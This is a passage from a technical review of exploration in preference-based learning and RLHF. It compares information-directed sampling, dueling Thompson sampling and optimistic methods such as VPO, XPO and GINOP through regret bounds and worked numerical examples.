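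A rough calculation shows how this affects regret. If A and B differ by δ, the learner needs about 1/δ² comparisons to tell which is better. If it can compare them directly, each comparison adds about δ to regret, for a total of about 1/δ. If it never finds out which is better, it may lose δT over T rounds. These two amounts both equal √T when δ = 1/√T. If each comparison instead adds 1 to regret, the total is 1/δ². This equals δT when δ = T^(−1/3), and both are then T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, that is a regret of about 10,000 instead of 1,000.

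Kirschner and colleagues prove that problems with finitely many actions fall into four classes according to their best achievable worst-case regret, ignoring logarithmic factors. This regret is zero if one action is best for every θ, of order √T if the problem is locally observable, and of order T^(2/3) if it is only globally observable. In all other problems, it grows in proportion to T. Duels fall into this last class if two options might each be the best and no chain of permitted comparisons connects them. IDS achieves the best rate in every class without taking the class as an input.

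For unrestricted duels, the bound is of order d√T log T. When only some pairs are allowed, it is of order (dWT log T)^(2/3), where W is the number of comparisons in the longest chain the learner needs. The constants are moderate. For three options with separate rewards between −1 and 1, and noise with a standard deviation of 1, the bound in the journal version drops below the largest possible loss after about a thousand duels, ignoring a small term that doesn't grow with T.

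The same conditions apply to the fixed partner, or baseline, in the algorithms of Qi and colleagues. Their regret counts only the learned policy, so in a one-step linear version of their problem an action earns x · θ and produces the signal (x − x₀) · θ plus noise, where x₀ belongs to the baseline. Subtracting the signals of two actions gives their reward difference plus noise, so the problem is locally observable. A poor baseline does no harm in this model, because a linear signal is equally precise at any distance. Human answers are not, because they saturate when the two options are far apart.

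### How the exponent sets the rate

The ordinary information ratio squares the regret. Lattimore and György (2020), in *Mirror Descent and the Information Ratio*, allow other powers. If κ is the power, the *generalised information ratio* is

Γ_κ = (expected regret)^κ / information gain.

The proof of the earlier regret bound still works, with κ-th roots in place of square roots. If Γ_κ never exceeds Γ* and the total information gain is at most I, then

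Regret(T) ≤ (Γ* · I)^(1/κ) · T^(1 − 1/κ).

With κ = 2 this gives √T, and with κ = 3 it gives T^(2/3). The right power is the one that keeps the ratio bounded as the learner becomes more certain.

Let Δ be the largest regret that the option that currently looks best could plausibly have. In the linear model, some available action always yields at least cΔ² nats of information, where c shrinks only logarithmically with time. With unrestricted duels, an action this informative has regret of about Δ. Its squared regret divided by its information is then at most about 1/c, however small Δ becomes, so the power κ = 2 works.

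If the informative action always incurs a regret of 1, the learner must take it rarely. Suppose it does so with probability Δ and otherwise takes the option that looks best. Its expected regret is then at most 2Δ, and its expected information gain is at least cΔ³. The ratio of squared regret to information gain can be as large as 4/(cΔ), which grows without limit as Δ shrinks, but the ratio with cubed regret is at most 8/c. The ratio is therefore bounded for κ = 3, and the regret is of order T^(2/3).

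The learner can approximately minimise the right ratio without knowing κ. Lattimore and György show that the mixture of actions that minimises the squared ratio also comes within a factor of 2^(κ−2) of the smallest ratio for any higher power κ. For κ = 3 this factor is 2, which raises the regret bound by only 26 per cent after the cube root. Ordinary IDS can therefore keep squaring the regret even in problems where √T regret is unattainable. Lattimore and György also show that a different algorithm, based on mirror descent, achieves the generalised bounds even if an adversary chooses the losses, not just on average over a prior.

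### Uneven noise and rare comparisons

The prior-free version of IDS comes from Kirschner and Krause's 2018 work on bandits in which some actions return noisier readings than others. In the notation of Kirschner and colleagues, the learner divides each action's signal vector by the standard deviation of its noise. With a single feature equal to 1 and a prior variance of 1, a first reading yields 0.347 nats of information if the standard deviation is 1, and 0.053 nats if it is 3. IDS may therefore choose a slightly worse action because its reading is more precise, which optimism with the usual bonus doesn't do.

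In 2021, Kirschner and Krause applied IDS to duels in which the learner observes the size of the difference between the two options, not only which one won. Such duels are useful when outside disturbances affect the measurements, because a disturbance that shifts both equally cancels out of the difference.

Comparisons may also be available only in some rounds. A chatbot, for instance, usually shows its user one answer and receives no comparison. In rounds without comparisons, the learner can only give the answer that looks best, and an information ratio for that round alone is useless because the information gain is zero. Kirschner and colleagues therefore also give a version that minimises a single ratio over all contexts, weighted by how often each occurs. They mention customer surveys, in which some clients agree to answer questions and others never do. The learner can question the willing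 clients more often to make up for the others.

This works as long as the learner can estimate every relevant difference in some context that occurs. If users compare two answers in only one conversation in a hundred, the bound on the squared ratio can be up to a hundred times as large, and the bound on regret up to ten times. The theorem requires the learner to know exactly how often each context occurs.

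### Human answers are not linear

People usually say which option they prefer, not by how much. Kirschner and colleagues allow such two-valued answers, coded as 1 and −1, provided that the average answer equals the reward difference. An option whose reward is higher by 0.2 must then win 60 per cent of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 0.4 must win 70 per cent. Reward differences can't exceed 1, because the average answer can't.

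Under the Bradley–Terry model, the average answer is instead tanh(Δ/2), where Δ is the reward difference. This curve is almost straight near zero. At a difference of 0.5, the average answer is 0.245, and a straight line with the same slope at zero would give 0.25. At a difference of 2, the average answer is 0.76, while the line would give 1. At 5, it is 0.99, while the line would give 2.5.

Rescaling the rewards can't remove these errors, because they are inconsistent with one another. Suppose A is better than B by 2 and B is better than C by 2. The average answer is then 0.76 in both duels. A linear model that fits both averages predicts 1.52 for A against C, but the true average is 0.96, so no choice of rewards lets the model fit all three duels.

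The linear formula for information gain can also rank questions in the wrong order. Suppose an option's reward is x · θ, where x is a single feature and θ is close to 1. In the linear model, a duel between options whose features differ by 5 carries 25 times as much Fisher information about θ as one between options that differ by 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the Fisher information is the squared feature difference times the link slope. This product is 0.166 for the wide pair and 0.197 for the narrow one. A learner that used the linear formula would strongly prefer the wide pair, although 99 per cent of the answers would favour the same option.

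In the method for uneven noise, Kirschner and Krause assume that the learner knows how noisy each action is. With comparisons, the noise depends on the reward difference, which the learner is trying to find out. A Bradley–Terry comparison is about as precise as a reading with a noise variance of one over the link slope, so a learner that knew the differences could scale down the signals of widely separated pairs. It could substitute its current estimate, but the theorem doesn't cover that. Kirschner and colleagues leave non-linear signals to future work.

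### Trajectories and unknown transitions

The framework has no states, so an action can't change what the learner will face next. It still covers trajectory comparisons if the learner knows the transition probabilities, because the learner can then treat each whole policy as an action and calculate its average features in advance. With linear signals, comparing two trajectories returns the difference between their policies' average features, multiplied by θ, plus noise that includes the chance variation between trajectories. The regret bound depends on the number of features, not the number of policies, but the learner would again have to search through all the policies.

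If the transitions are unknown, the learner doesn't know the average features of any policy, so it doesn't know φ_a or M_a, which the theory assumes are known. It also has to learn from both the states it passes through and the answers it receives, and only the answers depend on θ.

Recent work extends parts of this theory. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (2025) keeps the linear model but drops the assumption of a fixed random environment. Zhang and colleagues, whose 2026 analysis of saturation was discussed earlier, handle curved link functions in one-step duels. Qi and colleagues combine binary answers with unknown transitions. To apply Kirschner and colleagues' approach to that problem, a learner would have to calculate what it would learn from the answer itself while still uncertain where each policy leads.

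## Thompson sampling with comparisons

In Thompson sampling, the learner draws possible transitions and rewards from its posterior and plans as if they were true. Unlike in the method of Kirschner and colleagues, it therefore doesn't need to know in advance where each policy leads. Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019) applied Thompson sampling to trajectory comparisons in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, six years before Qi and colleagues adapted IDS to them.

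### Two draws and one answer

In each round of Dueling Posterior Sampling (DPS), the learner draws transition probabilities and a reward function from its posterior and uses dynamic programming to find the best policy for them. It then repeats this with a second, independent draw, so that the two policies can differ and it isn't always comparing a policy with itself. The learner runs both policies, a person says which trajectory is better, and the learner updates its posterior.

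For the transitions, the learner only has to count the moves it has observed. The rewards are harder, because one answer covers a whole trajectory. DPS lists how often each trajectory visits each state–action pair. Let xᵢ be the second trajectory's list minus the first's in round i, and let yᵢ be ½ if the second trajectory wins and −½ if it loses. In its simplest form, the regression estimates the rewards of all pairs as

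r̂ = M⁻¹ Σ yᵢxᵢ, with M = I + Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ.

The learner draws rewards from a normal distribution with mean r̂ and covariance M⁻¹ times a widening factor.

Suppose a trajectory through pairs a and b beats one through c and d. The estimates become 0.1 for a and b, and −0.1 for c and d. If a trajectory through a and d then beats one through b and c, the estimates become 0.2 for a, −0.2 for c, and 0 for b and d. If the trajectory through b and c wins instead, they become 0.2 for b, −0.2 for d, and 0 for a and c. The second comparison therefore determines whether a or b gets credit for the first win.

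### A guarantee in the limit

Novoseller and colleagues try to prove that the learner converges on the best policy, which Qi and colleagues assume. They argue that if the learner stopped visiting some state-action pairs, its posterior for their rewards would stay wide, and it would eventually draw rewards high enough to make it visit them again. However, comparisons can't detect a constant added to every reward, so only the differences between rewards can converge. Novoseller and colleagues are therefore wrong to claim, as part of their argument, that the rewards themselves converge.

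The regret bound uses the information ratio. Its information term includes the trajectories and the answer but no unseen rewards, so it avoids the repeated counting in the proof of Qi and colleagues. If the learner knows the transitions, the ratio is at most SA/2, and the entropy of the best policy is at most SH log A. In the earlier MDP with ten states, four actions and five steps, if a policy's partner comes from a fixed distribution, the bound for that policy drops below the largest possible loss after about 5,500 comparisons. The argument requires draws from the exact posterior, which the widened normal distribution only approximates.

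With unknown transitions, the guarantee holds only in the limit, where regret over T steps grows like S√(2AT log A). This limit needs care because the squared regret and the information gain both approach zero as the learner settles on the best policy, so their ratio depends on how fast each shrinks. The regret rate contains no factor for saturation because Novoseller and colleagues assume a linear link, whose slope is constant.

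The simulations mostly use the logistic link. They cover RiverSwim, which has six states and a small reward that can draw the learner away from a larger, distant one; random MDPs with ten states and five actions; and Mountain Car, in which a weak car must build up momentum to climb a hill within 500 steps. Over 100 runs per method, DPS clearly outperformed an earlier preference-based method that explores by taking random actions, and it was competitive with Thompson sampling that observed every reward.

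In RiverSwim, most versions did better with moderately noisy answers than with almost noiseless ones. Novoseller and colleagues explain that accurate answers make it harder to escape the small reward. At the lowest noise level, the better trajectory wins 99 per cent of comparisons even when the rewards differ by only 0.005, so the answers show which trajectory is better but rarely by how much.

### Deciding whether to ask

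Wu and Sun prove bounds on both the regret and the number of questions for a finite number of episodes. Their first algorithm is for linear MDPs with d features. It estimates the rewards from the answers so far and adds random noise, with more noise where the comparisons leave more uncertainty. It also adds noise to its estimates of future reward, then follows the policy that looks best.

A reward function with random noise added still assigns a reward to every step, so dynamic programming can use it directly. An optimistic bonus for a whole trajectory doesn't split into per-step bonuses, and the information in an answer doesn't split by step either. IDS therefore has no equally simple way to plan with comparisons.

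The learner pairs its new trajectory with one from the previous episode's policy. It asks a person to compare the two only if their reward difference changes by more than ε, on average, between two random draws of the reward function. This rule ignores saturation, meaning that the person's answer is already almost certain when the reward difference is large. For example, if the difference is equally likely to be 5 or 7, the average change between draws is 1, the same as if it were equally likely to be −1 or 1. But an answer provides 0.00125 nats of information in the first case and 0.111 in the second.

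With a suitable ε, regret over T episodes is of order T^(1−b) and the number of questions is of order T^(2b), for any b up to ½. Ignoring all other factors, regret over a million episodes is about 1,000 with a million questions and about 32,000 with a thousand questions. Sekhari and colleagues had proved that no algorithm can achieve a better trade-off between the powers of T.

The main term of the regret also contains √(κ + B²), where κ is one over the smallest link slope and B limits the size of the reward weights. Under the Bradley–Terry model, κ is 150 for rewards that can differ by 5. Another term doesn't grow with T but contains d^(17/2). In the MDP with ten states, this term exceeds 10²⁰ even without constants and logarithms. The theorem therefore shows how regret grows, but it can't be used to estimate how many episodes a real project needs.

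Wu and Sun's second algorithm is Thompson sampling in the strict sense. It draws transitions and rewards once per episode and uses the same kind of partner. Its Bayesian regret also grows like √T if it requests comparisons often enough. Here κ multiplies only the reward part of the bound, because the learner observes the transitions directly.

### A preference for hopeful models

Thompson sampling can explore too little even when the learner observes rewards. *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) attributes this to the posterior not favouring optimistic models enough. Feel-Good Thompson sampling therefore gives extra weight to models under which some action has a high reward, much as the optimistic posterior of Neu and colleagues does.

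Li, Zhao and Gu (2024), in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits*, adapted the idea to duels. Two earlier versions of Thompson sampling for duels, including the double Thompson sampling that researchers have since tried on language models, rely on counts of how often each option beats each other one. Such counts are of little use if the options change with every prompt. Optimistic methods already handled changing options by describing each one with a list of features, and Li and colleagues do the same. They draw two sets of reward weights for these features and choose the best answer under each. After every duel, they multiply a model's weight by

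exp(μ · (reward of its best answer − reward of the partner)),

in addition to the usual factor for how well it predicted the outcome. Subtracting the partner's reward means that a model gains nothing from assigning a higher reward to every answer.

Regret is provably at most of order d√T, apart from logarithms, whichever model is true, and no algorithm can achieve a better order in the worst case. The short statement of the theorem omits the bound's dependence on the slope of the link function. The full version contains the factor 10e^B for rewards between −B and B, where e^B is roughly the square root of one over the smallest slope. With five features, B = 3 and a uniform prior, the bound drops below the largest possible loss after about nine million duels.

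The simulations lasted only 2,500 rounds, with 32 options and 5 to 15 features. The new method had much lower regret than the optimistic methods, even though Li and colleagues tuned those for best performance. It also did well with μ set to zero, which reduces it to ordinary Thompson sampling with two draws. That simpler method may therefore explore enough in such problems, although the theorem doesn't cover it.

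### A posterior over future rewards

The algorithm in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (Feng and Fu, 2025) draws a function Q that gives the future reward of each action in each state, instead of drawing transitions and rewards separately. The learner must convert Q into rewards to calculate how likely a recorded answer is under Q, and this conversion requires the transition probabilities. The main analysis assumes these are known, and Feng and Fu argue that estimating them would not change the leading term.

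Their bound is of order κH√(dT), up to logarithms, where d measures the complexity of the possible Q functions. They give κ as 2 for the Bradley–Terry model, but it must be at least 4 because the slope of that model's link function is never more than ¼. Over five steps with rewards up to 1, Wu and Sun's formula gives κ as 150, which makes the bound 75 times as large as it is with κ = 2.

A more serious problem is that the proof bounds the error in Q at each step separately. Suppose we subtract 0.2 from the reward of every action at the first step and add 0.2 at the second. This doesn't change any comparison of whole trajectories, but it raises Q at the second step by 0.2. Comparisons of trajectories can't correct such an error, so the bound needs a different argument. Wu and Sun avoid the problem by measuring only errors in the reward difference between two trajectories.

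### When both draws agree

As the posterior narrows, two draws from it more often lead to the same policy. If the policy and the transitions are deterministic, the two trajectories are then identical and comparing them provides no information. Otherwise the trajectories can still differ by chance, but the learner no longer controls what it compares. Wu and Sun use the previous policy as the partner to avoid comparing similar trajectories. This helps less once the posterior is narrow, because the previous policy came from nearly the same posterior.

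Top-two Thompson sampling handles this by keeping the best option from the first draw and repeating the second draw until a different option comes out best. The three-option duel in the previous section shows the effect. A has a known reward of 0, C has a known reward of −2, and B's reward has a normal distribution with mean −0.5 and variance 1. After 24 duels, B's variance is 0.04 if the estimate hasn't changed.

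| Rule | A against B, at first | Expected regret | A against B, after 24 duels | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent draws | 43% | 0.352 | 1.2% | 0.0035 |
| Top-two sampling | 100% | 0.448 | 100% | 0.250 |
| IDS | 79% | 0.396 | 0.16% | 0.0008 |

At first, top-two sampling is close to IDS. Later it keeps incurring regret to check a question that is almost settled, while both other rules mostly compare A with itself. Agreement between the draws is therefore useful if performance in every round matters, but wasteful if the goal is to find the best option with as few questions as possible. In the later stage, two independent draws produce an informative duel only once in 81 rounds, yet a person still has to answer in every round.

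### Finding one good policy

*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner judged only on its final policy. The learner starts with N recorded comparisons, asks K more questions and then outputs one policy. Its *simple regret* is the difference in reward between the best policy and the one it outputs.

The rater can be unreliable in two ways. A parameter β sets how consistently they pick the option they consider better, and at β = 0 they pick either option with equal probability. They may also be wrong about which option is better, because their reward weights equal the true weights plus normal errors with variance 1/λ².

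Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning (PSPL) converts the recorded comparisons into a prior and then proceeds as in DPS, with two draws, two policies and one answer per round. At the end, it outputs the policy that is best under the most probable transitions and rewards. Agnihotri and colleagues call the method top-two, but the printed algorithm makes two independent draws and never redraws, so it can waste questions late in learning, as just described.

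For fixed N, their bound on simple regret is of order √(S²AH³/K), and they say that the bound shrinks exponentially as N grows and the rater becomes an expert. The bound has no separate factor for the link slope. β matters only for the recorded data, although the later answers come from the same rater.

The bound can't hold for a rater with lasting errors. Suppose a single unknown weight with a standard normal prior determines which of two policies is better, and λ = 1. Even unlimited answers reveal only the rater's opinion, which favours the worse policy in a quarter of cases. With λ = 50, as in the comparison with DPS, it does so in 0.6 per cent of cases. The printed formula for the rater's error rate makes a less knowledgeable rater more reliable, which suggests a sign error.

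The practical version approximates a posterior draw by randomly leaving out some of the data. It keeps each recorded comparison with probability 0.6 and each new one with probability 0.75, adds noise to the prior, and finds the most probable model. With 1,000 recorded comparisons, it had lower regret than DPS in RiverSwim and Mountain Car, though over only five runs. It also takes β and λ as inputs, so part of its advantage may come from being given information about the rater's reliability. Agnihotri and colleagues also report higher final rewards than with DPS in image generation.

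### Information ratios for yes-or-no outcomes

None of these bounds gives the information ratio when answers follow a logistic curve. The nearest results concern the *logistic bandit*, in which an action a succeeds with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β a · θ)). Both a and the unknown θ are d-dimensional vectors of length at most 1, so β now sets the steepness of the curve. The learner observes only whether each action succeeds, and regret is the number of successes lost by not always choosing the best action.

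Most earlier regret bounds grow like e^β. Dong, Ma and Van Roy (2019) bounded Thompson sampling's information ratio for β below 2, using a measure of the problem that can grow exponentially with d. Gouverneur, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Logistic Bandits*, prove that the ratio is at most

9d/(2α²)

for every β. Here α is the value of a · θ for the best action, under the θ for which that value is smallest. They also point out that Dong, Ma and Van Roy derived their regret bound from a theorem about a different kind of information ratio, so that derivation fails.

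The steepness drops out because it affects both parts of the ratio. The information gain is at least twice the posterior variance of the success probability. The squared regret is at most d times the variance of a closely related quantity, and that variance is at most nine times the posterior variance of the success probability. When saturation makes success probabilities nearly equal, the learner gains little information, but it also loses few successes by choosing the wrong action.

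The resulting regret bound is of order (d/α)√(T log(βT/d)). With ten features and α = 1, it drops below the largest possible loss after about 4,600 rounds for β = 10 and 5,700 for β = 100. A factor of e^β would grow e⁹⁰-fold over the same increase in β.

Comparisons with a fixed partner fit this model if success means beating the partner. The bound then applies to wins, but the learner's objective is reward. Against a partner worth −5, options worth 0 and 2 win with probabilities of 0.9933 and 0.9991. Choosing the worse option lowers reward by 2 but the win probability by only 0.0058, so converting the bound into reward can multiply it by about 350. If the partner might be the best option, α is zero and the bound is infinite. The partner therefore has to be clearly beatable, but not so poor that the options beat it almost every time.

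The result doesn't extend to duels in which the algorithm chooses both options. Pairing the best option with itself reveals nothing, whereas taking the best action in a logistic bandit still reveals something about its success rate. Gouverneur and colleagues suggest applying their analysis to the optimistic IDS of Neu and colleagues, but don't do so.

### Whether IDS has a proven advantage

IDS with the best action as its target minimises the information ratio, so the ceiling of 9d/(2α²) also applies to it. As with visible rewards, a shared ceiling doesn't prove that IDS is better than Thompson sampling.

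IDS has an advantage over Thompson sampling when some comparisons are unavailable. Suppose the learner can compare A and B only with C, which is always worse than both. Thompson sampling never draws C as the best option, so it keeps pairing A or B with itself, and its regret grows in proportion to T. Kirschner and colleagues prove that IDS has regret of order T^(2/3) in this case, at least when the average answer is linear in the reward difference. C corresponds to the revealing action in bandits with visible rewards.

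When all comparisons are available, the published regret bounds discussed so far don't establish an advantage for IDS. Qi and colleagues claim a better rate than Wu and Sun, but the two bounds measure different kinds of regret and the proof for IDS has serious gaps. A small example nevertheless suggests that IDS could do much better when answers saturate. In this example, a safe policy always earns 0, while a gamble earns −7 half the time and an unknown amount X otherwise. X is equally likely to be 6 or 8, so the gamble is worth −0.5 or 0.5 on average. A third policy earns 7 or −9 with equal probability, so it is worth −1 on average and is never the best.

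Thompson sampling never runs the third policy. When it compares the gamble with the safe policy, half the duels set X against 0, and the gamble almost always wins those. Duels with the safe policy therefore give only 0.00023 nats of information about X on average. Duels between the gamble and the third policy set X against 7 a quarter of the time and give 0.028 nats on average, 120 times as much. Removing all uncertainty about X would take at least 3,000 duels with the safe policy, but could take as few as 25 with the third.

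The third policy's duel with the gamble has an expected regret of 0.75 instead of 0.25, but its information ratio is 20 instead of about 270. IDS would therefore choose this duel, as long as it calculates the information in the person's answer itself. Qi and colleagues' rule wouldn't have this reason to choose it, because the rule counts X as visible whenever the gamble pays X, whichever trajectory the person compares the gamble with.

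## Choosing which pair of answers to compare

A language model can give so many answers to a prompt that calculating an information ratio for every pair is infeasible. Researchers who want such models to explore have mostly relied on optimism instead. An optimistic learner picks one answer to try, but a comparison needs two, and the second largely determines what the comparison reveals. Li and Yan prove that two natural ways of choosing the pair can fail for a very long time.

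### Optimism about differences

They study three methods: VPO (value-incentivised preference optimisation), SELM (self-exploring language models) and XPO, which comes from *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024). In each round, a person compares two answers. The learner then picks the reward function r that maximises

log-likelihood of all comparisons so far + α · J*(r),

where J*(r) is the largest value that any policy π can reach of

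E_π[r] − E_cal[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The log-likelihood measures how well r fits the data, and J*, weighted by α, adds optimism. E_π[r] is the average reward of answers from π, and E_cal[r] is the same average for another policy, the *calibration policy*. Subtracting E_cal[r] prevents the learner from raising J* just by adding the same amount to every reward, which wouldn't change how well r fits the comparisons. The learner instead favours reward functions under which some policy would be much better than the calibration policy. It then adopts the best policy for the r it has picked.

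VPO, XPO and SELM don't need a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows that the reward difference between two answers equals β times the difference in their values of log(π/π_ref). Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, uses this identity to train a language model directly on comparisons. The three methods add an optimistic term to the DPO objective.

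VPO draws both answers in the pair from the current policy. Li and Yan interpret XPO and SELM as drawing the second answer from the reference model, which serves as the calibration policy.

### Comparing two poor answers

Li and Yan's first example has one prompt and three answers. The good answer has a reward of 1, and the other two have rewards of 0. The reference policy gives all three equally often. The calibration policy gives the good answer more than half the time, but VPO uses this policy only in its formula and never draws answers from it.

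VPO's first two answers are both poor with probability 4/9. In that case, the comparison gives information only about the difference between the two poor answers, so the optimistic term alone sets the good answer's reward. Raising that reward increases the reward a policy could achieve, but it also increases the average reward of the calibration policy, which J* subtracts. J* grows more if the learner raises the rewards of the poor answers. VPO therefore gives the good answer a reward of 0 and at least one of the poor answers the maximum, r_max. This happens for every positive α because the data don't affect the choice.

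The next policy then gives the good answer with a probability of at most

1/(2 + exp(r_max/β)).

With r_max = 1 and β = 0.1, this probability is less than 1 in 22,000, so the next pair almost certainly consists of poor answers too, and the same thing happens again. Li and Yan conclude that, with probability at least 4/(9e), or about 0.16, VPO loses at least 1/2 in every round after the first until round exp(r_max/β)/2, which is about round 11,000 here. With β = 0.02, which is within the range that worked best for InstructGPT, this continues for more than 10²¹ rounds.

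The loss of 1/2 is a conservative figure for all values of β. At β = 0.1, the best policy scores 0.89 after the KL penalty, while a policy that gives only the two poor answers scores at most −0.04, so VPO loses at least 0.93 per round with such a policy. Averaged over all runs, including those in which it finds the good answer immediately, VPO loses at least 1,600 in total over the first 11,000 rounds.

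The proof assumes that the learner finds the exact maximum. A neural network trained for a limited number of steps probably wouldn't push an untested reward to its limit, especially if α is small. But the mismatch exists even without exact optimisation, because VPO is optimistic about the difference between its answers and the calibration policy's, and then measures the difference between two of its own answers.

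### A partner that always loses

An obvious fix is to draw the second answer from the calibration policy, as XPO and SELM do, according to Li and Yan. The second example shows what happens if that policy is poor. It has three answers, with rewards of 0, r_max and r_max − 2. The reference policy gives the worst answer with probability 1 − 2/κ and each of the others with probability 1/κ.

Suppose r_max = 10, κ = 1,000 and β = 0.1. The partner is the worst answer in 998 of 1,000 duels. The best answer beats it 99.995 per cent of the time and the second-best 99.97 per cent. If both have won every duel so far, the reward function that best fits the data assigns both the maximum reward, so the learner gives the two answers equally often. Duels between the two would quickly show which is better, since the better one wins 88 per cent of the time, but they happen only about once in a thousand rounds.

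Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 1/64, the learner loses at least 0.01 per round until round κ or exp(r_max)/2, whichever comes first. These bounds are also conservative. With the values above, there is about an 11 per cent chance that the learner goes a thousand rounds without a useful comparison or a surprising result, losing 0.93 per round. The proof is for an optimistic algorithm with a KL penalty, not for the algorithm of Qi and colleagues, though both use a fixed partner.

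### Letting the partner improve

In every round, Li and Yan's own algorithm updates the calibration policy to the current policy when it chooses the next reward function. It therefore looks for rewards under which some policy would be much better than the current one. It then compares an answer from the new policy with one from the old.

This corrects the error in the first example. If the current policy gives only the two poor answers, raising their rewards also raises the average that J* subtracts, whereas raising the good answer's reward increases J* by almost the full amount. The new policy therefore favours the good answer while the current policy gives a poor one, so the person makes the useful comparison between them.

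The regret bound is of order

κ^β · T^((β+1)/(β+2)),

times a polynomial in the number of answers A, the maximum reward and log T. Here κ limits how strongly the reference policy may favour an answer that people clearly like less. In the second example κ is 1,000, and at β = 0.1 the factor κ^β is only 2, while Li and Yan argue that a fixed reference partner leads to regret at least proportional to κ. The exponent of T is 0.524 at β = 0.1 and 2/3 at β = 1. Over a million rounds, T^0.524 is about 1,400, compared with 1,000 for √T.

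The bound contains no factor for saturation, because the algorithm soon stops drawing the pairs that would cause it. If one answer's reward is higher than another's by 2, the best policy at β = 0.1 multiplies the worse answer's probability relative to the better one by e⁻²⁰, or about 2 in a billion. Once the learner has roughly estimated the difference, neither policy is likely to produce the worse answer.

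Earlier bounds for VPO, XPO and SELM grow like √T, but contain factors that are exponential in quantities such as r_max/β. With r_max = 1 and β = 0.1, a factor of exp(r_max/β) is e¹⁰, and the faster-growing bound is smaller for any T below about 10¹⁸², other factors being equal. Li and Yan conjecture that a learner can't achieve the √T rate without exponential factors when there is a KL penalty.

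The guarantee covers only bandits, with no prompts and no features that would let the learner generalise from one answer to another. With ten answers, a maximum reward of 1 and no KL penalty, the bound drops below the largest possible loss after about 17,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. The bound grows with A², where A is the number of answers, so it is useless for a language model that can write 10⁴⁰ different ten-word answers from a vocabulary of 10,000 words.

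SE-POPO, the algorithm in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, allows both prompts and features. It keeps the same partner for an interval of many rounds, then replaces it with the policy learned during that interval. Its optimistic term favours reward functions under which the new policy would often beat the current partner. Because this term is measured in win probability instead of reward, saturation does no harm within an interval. The learner doesn't yet need to distinguish between answers that beat the partner equally often.

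Suppose the best answer is worth 10 more than the first partner and beats it almost every time. With ten features, a few thousand comparisons are enough to find an answer whose win rate against the partner is within about five percentage points of that, again ignoring constants and logarithms. An answer that wins 95 per cent of the time is worth 2.9 more than the partner. When it becomes the next partner, the best answer is about 7 better than the new partner. After enough intervals, the partner is good enough that an answer close to the best in win rate is also close in reward. If an answer is at most 1 better than its partner, its reward shortfall against the best answer is at most 20R_max times its shortfall in win rate, where R_max is the largest possible reward difference.

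The number of comparisons needed to find a policy within ε of the best is of order

d · R_max⁷ / ε²,

up to logarithmic factors and one for the number of candidate reward functions. The main theorem assumes that win probabilities are linear in d known features of the pair, though an appendix relaxes this. The KL penalty also has to shrink as the number of rounds grows.

SE-POPO's bound grows quickly with R_max because it depends on the seventh power. SE-POPO was designed to improve on regret bounds like e^(R_max) · √T, which corresponds to about e^(2R_max)/ε² comparisons. For R_max between roughly 1.6 and 6.6, e^(2R_max) is smaller than R_max⁷. At R_max = 10, the new bound is smaller by a factor of about 50, and its advantage grows rapidly as R_max increases further.

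### Choosing both answers together

Two papers from September 2026 try to combine the √T rate with a main term free of exponential factors. They drop the KL penalty and count the regret of both answers. Zhang and colleagues first take the answer a that looks best under the current estimate r₁. As its partner they take the answer b with the highest value of

r₁(b) + 2 · (the most by which b's advantage over a could plausibly exceed its estimate).

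The partner should therefore look good, and its difference from a should be uncertain. The factor of 2 lets the proof show that the pair's total regret is at most the error in one estimate of the difference between a and b, plus twice the error in another. The person compares this same pair, so the feedback reduces both errors.

Keeping the partner's regret low can pay even if only the first answer matters, because a comparison with a poor partner may be saturated.

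Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, choose both answers at once. Their algorithm, GINOP, picks the pair (x, y) that maximises

f(x) + f(y) + w(x, y).

Here f is the reward function that best fits the data, and w(x, y) is the largest disagreement between plausible reward functions about the difference in reward between x and y. The disagreement is zero when an answer is compared with itself.

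With this rule, the average regret of the two answers is at most w(x, y). Let z be the best answer. The learner chose (x, y) over (x, z), so f(z) + w(x, z) is at most f(y) + w(x, y). The true advantage of z over x is at most f(z) − f(x) + w(x, z), and therefore at most f(y) − f(x) + w(x, y). By the same argument, the advantage of z over y is at most f(x) − f(y) + w(x, y). Averaging the two bounds cancels the f terms and leaves w(x, y). A pair can therefore have high regret only if the difference between its answers is uncertain, and comparing them reduces that uncertainty.

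Both rules behave the same way in the earlier three-option duel, where B's estimated reward is 0.5 below A's, with a standard deviation of 1. If "plausible" means within two standard deviations, both rules compare A with B until B's standard deviation falls to 0.125. That takes 63 duels if the estimate doesn't change and each duel is as informative as a reading with unit noise. After that, they compare A with itself. IDS reduces its exploration much earlier and rarely compares A with B after 24 duels.

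For rewards that are linear in d features, Ben Yahmed and colleagues prove a regret of order

d√T + κd³,

up to logarithms, where κ is now one over the smallest link slope. The main term matches the lower bound of order d√T that Li and colleagues proved in 2024, as does the main term of Zhang and colleagues in d and T. Neither of the 2026 bounds removes the exponential factor entirely. It remains in a second term, which doesn't grow with T apart from logarithms. In the bound of Zhang and colleagues this factor is squared, which is why their main term took 700 billion rounds to dominate in the earlier example with one feature and rewards between −3 and 3. For GINOP the same calculation gives about 160,000 rounds, or 1.6 billion with ten features, though its formula leaves out some factors that depend on the range of rewards.

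Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that learning from preferences can be as statistically efficient as learning from rewards. This is true of the order of the main term, but even when the two answers are equally good, the learner needs four times as many comparisons as reward readings with unit noise. With ten features, the second term is also larger than the main term for any realistic number of comparisons.

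Ben Yahmed and colleagues also criticise the *localised eluder dimension*, the complexity measure on which Zhang and colleagues build. The measure applies only once the learner's estimates are close to the truth, and they calculate that in its original use the regret before that point can grow in proportion to T. Zhang and colleagues limit the number of these early rounds separately, which produces the large second term in their bound, so the criticism doesn't seem to invalidate the bound.

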